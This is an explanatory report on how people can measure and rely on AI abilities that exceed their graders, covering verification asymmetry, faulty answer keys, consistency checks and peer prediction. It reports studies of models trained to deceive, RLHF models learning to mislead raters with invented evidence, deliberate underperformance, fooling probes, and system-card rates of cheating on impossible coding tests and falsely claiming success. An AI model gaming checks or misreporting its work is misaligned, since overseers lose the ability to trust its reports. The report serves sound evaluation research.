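# Eliciting and relying on AI capabilities that humans cannot evaluate

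## What does it mean that humans cannot evaluate an AI's output?

Computers can produce correct results that no person can confirm by reading them. One example from outside today's AI is *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017), which answered a question about whole numbers that had been open for a century. The question is how large n can be if each number from 1 to n is painted one of five colours and no sum a + b = c has all three of its numbers in the same colour (a and b may be the same number). With two colours the answer is 4, and a reader can see why in a minute. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. That leaves no colour for 5, because red fails on 1 + 4 and blue fails on 2 + 3. With five colours the answer is 160.

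A program can find a colouring that works for 160 in less than a minute, and a person could check the 6,400 sums by hand over a weekend. Showing that 161 is impossible means ruling out more than 10¹¹² colourings. Heule's programs needed over 14 years of processor time for that, spread across many machines, and produced a proof that fills two petabytes. A person reading a thousand characters a minute would need almost four million years to read it. A separate program, which has itself been formally proved correct, checked every step and accepted the proof. So there are good grounds for believing the result even though nobody has read the whole proof.

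Heule knew how his search programs worked, and his question had a yes-or-no answer that a second program could check. People who use AI systems often have neither advantage. Nobody designed by hand how a language model reaches an answer, and people often ask for things that no program can check, such as a research plan or a policy.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers so that the words that actually came next get a higher probability. Nobody has to grade the model's predictions, because the text itself contains the answers. The resulting model continues documents. To make it answer requests, developers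 next train it on demonstrations, which are good answers that people wrote, and then on ratings. People score or compare the model's own answers, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings, so people don't have to read every answer.

For mathematics and code, a program often takes the rater's place. It compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out the arithmetic of one widely used method. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, each answer gets a reward r, and its "advantage" is

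advantage = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of four is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns about quality at this stage only through the score r, so if the scorer cannot tell the four answers apart and gives them all the same score, every numerator is zero and the round gives no information about which answer was better.

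The *grader* is the person or program that assigns that score. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the system and of the grader's impression. A grader can lack ground truth, as a teacher does when marking an exam from a faulty answer key.

A *capability* is what a system can do under some feasible way of prompting, training or equipping it, whether or not it does so by default. *Elicitation* is any procedure (a prompt, a tool, further training) meant to make a system show a capability it already has. An *elicitation failure* occurs when the system has the capability but the procedure does not bring it out. For example, a model fresh from pretraining that is asked for the capital of Peru may continue with four more quiz questions, because that is how quiz sheets look. If the word "Answer" is added after the question, the model gives Lima. A handful of training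 examples that change a model's manner clearly elicits something that was already there, and months of training on a new subject clearly teaches the model something new, but nobody has a sharp line between elicitation and teaching.

### Why checking is usually easier, and where it stops being so

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a filled-in one takes a minute or two, because each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes just has to contain the digits 1 to 9 once. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* to illustrate that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Computer science makes the idea precise with two classes of problems, P and NP, which *The P vs NP problem*, a post on the mathematician Anthony Bonato's website, also explains with sudoku. P contains the problems whose answers one can find quickly, and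 NP contains those whose answers one can verify quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether NP contains any others is an open question, so nobody has proved that there are problems whose answers are quick to verify but not quick to find.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Leike (2023) extends the idea well beyond puzzles. Buyers can choose sensibly between phones they could never build. If someone points out a suspect line of code, a programmer can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it.

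But checking an answer is sometimes as hard as producing it, or harder. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests can make a tedious check instant, but someone has to be able to write the key.

Claims about every possible case are especially hard to check. One bad input proves that a program has a bug, but proving that it has none requires an argument that covers every input. The Schur problem involves both kinds of claim. A Schur colouring of 160 numbers can be inspected directly, but the claim that 161 numbers have no such colouring is about all possible colourings. Heule needed a little more than 36 years of processor time to check the proof of that claim, about two and a half times what the solving took.

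How hard an output is to evaluate also depends on what the producer supplies with it. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The check is easy if the two primes are supplied as well. An AI system's answer may come with no such help, or with supporting reasons that are harder to judge than the answer. Leike acknowledges exceptions from cryptography to the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, but for him what matters is whether the principle holds for the tasks people care about.

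### Five conditions under which the check is missing

People say "humans cannot evaluate it" about situations that have little in common. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. At least five situations are worth distinguishing, because they leave people with different amounts of evidence for judging the output.

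In the mildest case, humans could check the output, but doing so would be too expensive. A team of fact-checkers could check every claim in a thousand-page report, but they couldn't keep up with an AI system that produced one such report an hour. Sampling helps a good deal. If the team checks 200 claims chosen at random and finds 10 wrong, the error rate is probably between 3 and 9 per cent, however many claims there are in total. A commenter on the LessWrong post expects AI to take over work that is expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify work. That seems right, since people can find out whether this kind of work is correct by paying for more checking.

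Sometimes people can't evaluate an output until they see its outcome. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, to use Wei's example, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Forecasts are easier to evaluate because they come true or fail on a known date and a forecaster builds up a record, but anyone who has to decide before that date still doesn't know whether the forecast is right.

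A machine may be able to check reasoning that a person cannot follow, as with the Schur proof and the November 2026 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Riemann proof ran to about 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, although one team soon compressed it to about 76,000, as Datta (2026) reported in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. Shortening a proof does not always make it more readable. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) shrank a proof of almost 200 terabytes to a 68-gigabyte certificate, from which anyone can rebuild the original. The certificate is more convenient for computers but does not help a person follow the argument.

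People can rank chess engines against one another, but they can't measure how far the strongest one is from perfect play. The engines play far better than any human, so no grandmaster can reliably say whether a given move was the best one, and computers can prove it only in positions with very few pieces. But if two engines play a thousand games, the rules determine the result of each, and nobody has to understand the strategy to see who won, as Leike remarks.

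For some tasks, nobody knows how to check the output. Leike doubts, for example, that anyone has a good system for telling what good economic policy is. A country cannot repeat the same years under a different policy to compare the results. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a more dangerous variant, which it calls "unsafe to verify". In principle, one could learn whether a method for controlling a superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability) works by building the superintelligence and watching it. But if the method failed, the test itself would cause a catastrophe.

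### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Tasks also differ in whether people agree on what counts as success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether they have been met. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Fuzzy tasks aren't necessarily difficult, since almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though almost no one can write down the rule for doing so.

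A task is *hard to supervise* when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Judgement that is only slow or noisy does not qualify, and a majority vote can reduce noise. Suppose each of eleven reviewers is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 92 per cent of the time, and adding reviewers would raise that figure. But if all the reviewers make the same mistake, the majority makes it too, and adding reviewers with the same flaw does not correct it.

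Being hard to evaluate is therefore different from being fuzzy. The Schur proof is precise, but humans cannot read it, whereas the bus example is fuzzy but easy to evaluate.

Researchers disagree about how easily humans can evaluate research. Leike claims that academic work, including alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), is easier to evaluate than to produce. Bowkis and colleagues counter with the example of the aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to drop it. The example also gives Leike some support, since physicists did correct the mistake. But they did so with the help of an experiment they could run safely, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks safe feedback of that kind. *Can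 we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, including empirical alignment research, but that conceptual research has to rely on "humans think about it", a comparatively weak check. This distinction seems more useful than either general claim, because it makes the answer depend on the feedback that a given piece of research can get.

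### Does the ability exist, can anyone draw it out, may people rely on it?

For a task like sudoku, each of these three questions has a routine answer. We can give a model a thousand puzzles and count the correct grids. We can then try better prompts, or train the model with the checking program as grader, and see whether the count goes up. When we use the model, we can run the checker on every grid and discard the failures. Even a poor solver is then useful, because a model that is right one time in ten will produce a correct grid after about ten tries on average, as long as its errors vary from try to try.

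Suppose a finance ministry asks a model for an economic policy, and a panel of economists gives the proposal a low mark. The model may be unable to do the task. It may also be able to do it, but need a different prompt or further training to produce something better. Or the proposal may be good and the panel failed to see it. The low mark fits all three explanations, so it does not measure the model's ability.

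Training will not solve this problem, because the panel's marks would have to serve as the reward r, and the model would drift towards whatever the panel likes. The ministry would learn little from a high mark, since a sound policy and a persuasive bad one would both earn it. To act on the proposal, the ministry would have to trust either the panel's judgment or the model's record on other tasks.

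Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the more easily a person or program can check the answers to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to produce them. This is a rule of thumb, and it covers only what developers can train for directly. A model trained on tasks that people can check could also become good at a task that nobody can check, and no grader's score would reflect that ability.

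## How can ability be measured once a system is better than its graders?

Most tests of AI systems compare the system's answers with answers that people wrote beforehand. This works while the people know more than the system. As the system approaches their level, mistakes in the answer key increasingly determine its score, and a system that has surpassed the people who wrote the key can score lower than one that has only learned to imitate them.

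### What a faulty answer key does to a score

Take a test of 1,000 yes/no questions whose labels (the answers that count as correct) are right 90 per cent of the time. A model is right on 98 per cent of the questions, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the labellers' mistakes. On the 900 questions with a right label, the model gives the right answer 882 times and earns 882 points. On the 100 questions with a wrong label it gives the right answer 98 times, and each of those costs it a point. It earns only 2 points there, for the two questions on which it makes the same mistake as the label. If p is the model's accuracy and q is the accuracy of the labels,

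score = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884

| Model | Questions it really gets right | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on 2% of questions, independently of the labels | 98% | 88.4% |
| Reproduces the labels, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

The least accurate of the three models gets the highest score. The other two are hard to tell apart, because their scores differ by only 1.6 points and chance typically moves a score on 1,000 questions by about one point.

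In practice, a model's errors are rarely independent of its labellers' errors. Models learn from text that people wrote, so a question that misleads the labellers may well mislead the model too. When both give the same wrong answer, the model is marked correct.

A partial remedy is to recheck the questions on which the model and the labels disagree. The 98 per cent model disagrees with the labels on 116 questions and is right on 98 of them. Rechecking those 116 would therefore find nearly all the bad labels, provided that the checkers can recognise the right answer once someone points to it.

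### The correction of FrontierMath

Something like this happened in 2026 to *FrontierMath*, one of the best-known mathematics tests. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson (2024) introduced it on behalf of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It contained several hundred very hard problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch later estimated how many of the problems were out of reach for the models of the day. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious.

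Both figures were far too low. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 out of 350, or 42 per cent.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. Scores rose for all models on the corrected version, and the ranking stayed much the same. Under the formula above, a better model also still scores higher when errors are independent, but on a compressed scale. If all 147 errors had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent on the old version. Anyone who took that score to mean the model failed on four problems in ten would have mistaken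 errors in the answer key for errors by the model. Epoch could repair the test because mathematicians could still settle each disputed problem.

### Contests that need no expert judge

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim considers how someone in 1970 could have tracked the progress of chess programs. At the time, the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. One way would have been to have grandmasters grade the programs' moves. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades, because the programs with the best grades would also have been the strongest. It would have stopped working by the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters chose were no longer always the ones that won games. A decade later, every engine was better than the best humans, and grandmasters' grades would not have shown which engine was stronger.

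Chess didn't run into this problem because engines play each other. According to Manheim, that is how people know that engines did not pull far ahead of the best grandmasters until about ten years after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. The usual way to turn game results into a scale is the Elo rating. If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected share of the points is

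1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 200 points thus means winning about 76 per cent of the points. The scale has no top.

Rating systems by results requires that they can compete against each other and that fixed rules decide who won, as in chess and Go. Trading on a market and attacking or defending a computer network come close, because profits and break-ins can be counted. Forecasters can also compete, once the events they predicted have happened. But there is no such contest for medical diagnosis, treatment, economic policy or the interpretation of research. When two doctors prescribe different drugs, for example, no fixed rules decide which prescription wins.

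Manheim notes that language models now get perfect scores on the hardest human mathematics and programming contests, which therefore can't show which of two contestants with perfect scores is stronger. He still expects people to notice superhuman mathematics, because they can check a rigorous proof of something that no human managed to prove.

### Ratings based on what people prefer

Developers often compare models head to head, as in a chess match, on tasks that have no rules for winning. In Bowman and Schiefer, *Intelligence Testing*, an early interview with two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Bowman describes how this worked there. Contractors chatted with a model that gave two responses at a time, for example one from an old version and one from a new version, and picked the one they preferred. The researchers turned the win rates into scores. Bowman calls this "a somewhat blunt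 tool" but says it at least puts whole families of models on one scale.

Like a chess rating, a rating based on people's preferences between models has no ceiling at 100 per cent. But people decide the winner here, instead of the rules of a game, so the rating is limited by what they can judge. Suppose a new model improves on the old one only on questions that are too hard for the raters. They will choose by tone or length, or roughly at random, so the two models will tie or the more pleasing one will win. Preference ratings are therefore poor evidence about anything beyond the raters' knowledge, though they are reasonable evidence about help that users can judge for themselves, such as a clearer explanation of something they already half understand.

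### Waiting for the outcome

Real-world outcomes can sometimes show whether an answer was right when no expert could judge it. Manheim's example is self-driving cars, which he considers superhumanly safe because they get into fewer accidents than human drivers. But accident counts measure only part of this ability, because the cars have to keep to the speed limit. Nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

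Evidence that a model outperformed its graders can exist without anyone using it. Suppose a model checks 1,000 scans and finds the 20 cancers that radiologists find, plus five that no radiologist can see. Graded against the radiologists' readings, the five extra findings count as false alarms, and a weaker model that found only the 20 looks better. A year later, any doctor can diagnose those five cancers. The model gets credit only if somebody compares the new diagnoses with its findings, which Manheim thinks is unlikely.

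Treatment is harder still, because if a model recommends a drug that looks wrong to the doctors, they won't prescribe it, and nobody finds out what it would have done. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a parallel from the courts, where nobody can verify a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is in jail. Records of outcomes therefore mostly cover advice that people were willing to follow, and the cases most likely to be missing are those in which the system's judgment was better than its users'.

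### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems can serve as a test if there is a reliable way to check solutions, and they avoid the risk of errors in an answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult among those still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

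Epoch ran each of five models once on every problem and stopped a run when it had cost $300 or taken 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a fixed list of problems lets outsiders calculate an AI system's success rate. Outsiders can't do this from AI companies' announcements, because companies publish their successes and usually don't disclose their failures. Successes on the list are also substantial, because Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it.

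The score also depends on things other than mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep known result from scratch. The model's prices also affect the score. Astra also disproved problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, but Epoch left this out of the score because the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices. The test also covers only solving problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

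Other tests built on open problems involve different compromises. HorizonMath and Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems require a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. Most research questions call for a general proof instead, so they don't fit this format. An estimated 10 to 40 per cent of the problems in Epoch's set have no solution of the required kind. First Proof used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Four AI systems produced 39 submissions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. This format works for almost any kind of mathematics, but it needed thirty expert referees, and testing each new system requires them again.

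### Catching contradictions

When a question has no answer key and its solution can't be checked, a tester can still ask several related questions and see whether the answers are consistent. Fluri and colleagues generalized this idea. The tester chooses related inputs whose correct answers must also be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. For example, the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by 2040 cannot be smaller than the number by 2032. If a model's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester does not learn which.

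Consistency checks can expose a system's errors even when no human can grade its answers. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, rates positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position does not change who should win. Yet across 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move that was a blunder, then put the chance at zero once the move was played. Comparing Leela's ratings in this way lets an amateur find errors that its tournament results would not show.

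Language models of the time did much worse. The probabilities a model gives for an event and its opposite should add up to one. GPT-4's total was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9 per cent of question pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo's on 52.6 per cent. GPT-3.5-turbo also made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it denied bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

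Passing consistency checks proves little about ability. A forecaster who answers "50 per cent" to every question is consistent about every event and its opposite without knowing anything about either. The number of violations found also depends on how thoroughly one searches. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they searched for chess positions likely to cause failures instead of choosing positions at random.

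Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistency at least goes along with accuracy. They measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could lock in. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it a $1 ticket on each party for 60 cents. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The actual measure uses a market whose prices move with each trade, which makes small contradictions near 0 or 100 per cent count for more. For an event with probability a and its opposite with probability b, the guaranteed profit is

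−2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

It is zero when a + b = 1 and about 0.01 for a = 0.5 and b = 0.6.

The more consistent forecasters were also more accurate on resolved questions. For some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but for others it was weak. The researchers then built a forecaster that repaired its own contradictions before answering. It became more consistent on the checks it was built for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency thus seems to accompany good forecasting, but a developer can also produce it without making the forecasts better. It is therefore informative mainly about models that nobody has trained to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so the correlation can be tested over a longer period.

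### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

Another approach uses several models and asks whether one model's answer helps to predict another's. Economists developed this idea, *peer prediction*, to get honest answers from people when nobody can verify them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Two models answer the same question. A third model, called the expert, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely the second model's answer is, first without seeing the first model's answer and then after seeing it. The first model's score is

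log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

If the first answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is log(0.6/0.2), about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate to 0.1, the score is about −0.7. The answering models swap places so that each gets a score. The expert only makes the estimates, and no one needs the correct answer. The idea is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip, but someone who doesn't understand it can't predict the answers of those who do. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants share the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying as long as the others are honest.

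In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert model about sixty times smaller. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In other tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert. They suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the answers it reads because it can't work out the right one alone, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more and loses more points.

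The results are uneven, though. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and true accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. A stronger expert can make the scores less reliable. In a comparison with fairly small models, the scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert were negatively correlated with correctness. Qiu and colleagues advise testing experts on tasks with known answers, which requires some ground truth. The method also needs enough honest models. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the models were deceptive. The method withstood deception better with a much smaller expert.

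Models can agree on a falsehood without deception, by making the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer considerably more often if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Agreement is therefore weakest as evidence among the strongest models, which people most need help evaluating.

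### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A single success can show that a system has an ability, without any estimate of its error rate. In 2019 the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture that they could not prove then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that an AI system later solved the problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof". This holds only if the check was sound and the answer was neither a lucky guess nor in the training data. A single success also doesn't show how reliably the system can solve such problems.

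A failure has many more possible explanations, and chance is one of them. After the official run on the Erdős set, Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and the number of solved problems rose from two to five. Astra proved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. If its true chance of success on such a problem is one in three, three attempts will all fail about 30 per cent of the time. More generally, after n independent attempts that all fail, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 63 per cent after three failures, 26 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after a hundred. For most of the problems that Astra never solved, Epoch made between two and five attempts.

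A limit of this kind also can't be assumed to hold in another set-up. According to a comment under the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI's earlier model o3-mini scored 11 per cent on FrontierMath when Epoch ran it, while OpenAI had announced at least 25 per cent, perhaps thanks to more computing power or better tools. The Erdős problems were also solved faster than Epoch's trials suggested. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. A model may also fail on purpose. Bowman answered "Not very" when the interviewer asked how confident he would be that an ability is absent after his team had tried hard to elicit it and failed.

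Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when many people have tried different methods. But using either successes or failures as evidence requires someone who can recognise a success. A model may already have proposed the right treatment or policy, but if doctors or economists wrongly reject it, the answer will be recorded as a failure.

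## Why can training fail to draw out an ability that graders cannot recognise?

When a model does badly on a task, its developers can reword the request, train the model on examples of the task done well, or let it try many times and reinforce the attempts that people rate highly. These methods rely on people to write a usable request, provide good examples or judge the attempts correctly. People may be unable to do this if the model is better at the task than they are.

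### Asking and showing

Prompting is the least demanding method, because whoever writes the prompt has to describe the task but need not know how to do it. However, the model has to respond with its best attempt, and pretraining teaches it to continue text as people would. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of a model told to fool a probe, a program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour. The model might write what a person would write if given that instruction, instead of working out what would fool the probe. Developers can try many wordings, but if they cannot recognise a good answer, they will pick the wording whose answers look best.

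Training on demonstrations needs someone who can do the task. For every word of a demonstration, the training procedure gives the model a penalty of

−log(probability the model gave to the demonstrator's word)

and adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller. Suppose a doctor writes down a wrong diagnosis, and the model gives that diagnosis a probability of 5 per cent and the correct one 90 per cent. The penalty is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. If the model moves to 80 per cent on the doctor's wrong diagnosis, the penalty falls to about 0.2. Training thus pushes the model towards every mistake of the doctor's that it can predict. Random slips do less harm, because the model cannot predict them, and under some conditions a trained model can end up better than the people it learned from.

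A highly skilled demonstrator can also set a bad example. Redwood Research points out that AI agents work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did. A person who finds each attempt tiring thinks for a long time and tries twice, whereas an agent may do better by trying a hundred variants. Training the agent to copy the person's habits may make it worse at the task.

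Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because nobody has to show the model how to do anything. But the model can only learn from attempts it makes. If it uses the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 10 per cent chance of it appearing in 1,000 attempts, and even a perfect grader cannot reward an answer that never appears. People can suggest a strategy if they can think of it, but Redwood Research doubts that they always can. For example, there are many ways to hide a message in innocent-looking text, and people may not guess which ones suit a model. When a good attempt does appear, someone still has to rate it above the bad ones.

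### How approval can favour the wrong answer

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly nine times out of ten. The correct answer is strange, and graders approve it only 60 per cent of the time. One time in ten, the model gives a wrong answer that reads well, and graders approve that 80 per cent of the time. In a simple form of training on ratings, the developers collect 1,000 answers, keep the approved ones and train the model to produce answers like those.

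The graders approve 540 of the 900 correct answers and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore make up 80 of the 620 that the developers keep, or 12.9 per cent instead of 10. If the model learns to reproduce these proportions, the next round starts from there. Each round multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 0.8/0.6, so after n rounds

odds of a wrong answer = (1/9) × (4/3)ⁿ

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers that graders approve |
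|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 62% |
| 4 | 74% | 65% |
| 8 | 47% | 71% |
| 16 | 8% | 78% |

Developers who watch only the approval rate will see steady improvement and have every reason to continue.

Other training methods differ in speed but push in the same direction. The method described at the start of the report compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. If w is the share of wrong answers, the average approval is 0.6 + 0.2w. A wrong answer is then expected to score 0.2 × (1 − w) above that average, and a correct one 0.2 × w below it. As long as the model still gives both kinds of answer, training makes the wrong one more likely.

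The model could do the task from the beginning, so its failure after sixteen rounds does not mean it lacks the capability. A different prompt might still elicit the correct answer, but the graders would give that answer lower marks, and the developers would probably discard the prompt.

The graders need not be very accurate for training to work, as long as they approve correct answers more often than wrong ones on average. If they approved 60 per cent of correct answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, each round of training would multiply the odds of a wrong answer by 5/6, so wrong answers would gradually disappear.

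Hiring more graders would not help, because averaging their ratings reduces random error but not a bias they share. With the original approval rates of 60 per cent for the right answer and 80 per cent for the wrong one, and 100 independent graders for each answer, the wrong answer gets the higher average about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Training on ratings usually improves answers at first, which makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, 190 contain blatant errors, which graders approve only 10 per cent of the time, and ten contain persuasive errors. After two rounds, the share of correct answers rises from 80 to 97 per cent because the blatant errors have almost vanished. But the persuasive errors become more common relative to correct answers in every round. After ten rounds the share of correct answers has fallen to 82 per cent, and after sixteen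 it is below half.

The share of errors that are persuasive also rises, from 5 per cent at the start to 77 per cent after two rounds. Bowkis and colleagues expect this effect in AI-produced research. They argue that because developers train research agents to win human approval, the agents' mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Finding few mistakes in such an agent's work is therefore weaker evidence that the work is sound than finding few in an untrained model's work.

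Developers can limit the damage by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. They then maximise average approval minus β times a measure of how far the model's answers have shifted, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With the usual measure, the result in the original example is

odds of a wrong answer = (1/9) × e^(0.2/β)

The share of wrong answers rises from 10 per cent to 14 per cent with β = 0.5, 45 per cent with β = 0.1 and 86 per cent with β = 0.05. The penalty controls how far training moves the model, but not in which direction. A strong penalty also limits improvement on questions that the graders judge well.

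### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has this effect. They compared models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems, all with known answers. Human subjects had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

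After training, the models convinced the subjects more often but did not solve the tasks better. The rate at which subjects accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Although nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, they learned to support wrong answers in the reading task with selected or invented evidence. In programming, they produced faulty programs that passed the tests the subjects thought of, and the code was harder to read.

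The models are old, and the subjects had only a few minutes to check each program, so people with more time might have caught many of the errors. But much of the rating that developers rely on also happens under time pressure. The experiment shows that the worked example can happen in practice. The researchers could see this only because they knew the correct answers. If they had relied on their subjects' verdicts, they would have recorded an improvement.

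### False claims of success on impossible tasks

If a tester gives a model an impossible task, any claim to have completed it is false, so nobody has to grade the work. Developers now report such tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Bowkis and colleagues use two of the results to support their claim that misleading behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished one in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Greenblatt on models that oversell incomplete work.

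The figure of 45 per cent is for Claude Opus 4.7 without any special instructions. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a summary of Anthropic's document, the rate fell to 12.5 per cent when the prompt told the model not to cheat. Together with *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, it gives these rates of cheating:

| Model | No special instruction | Instruction not to cheat |
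|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

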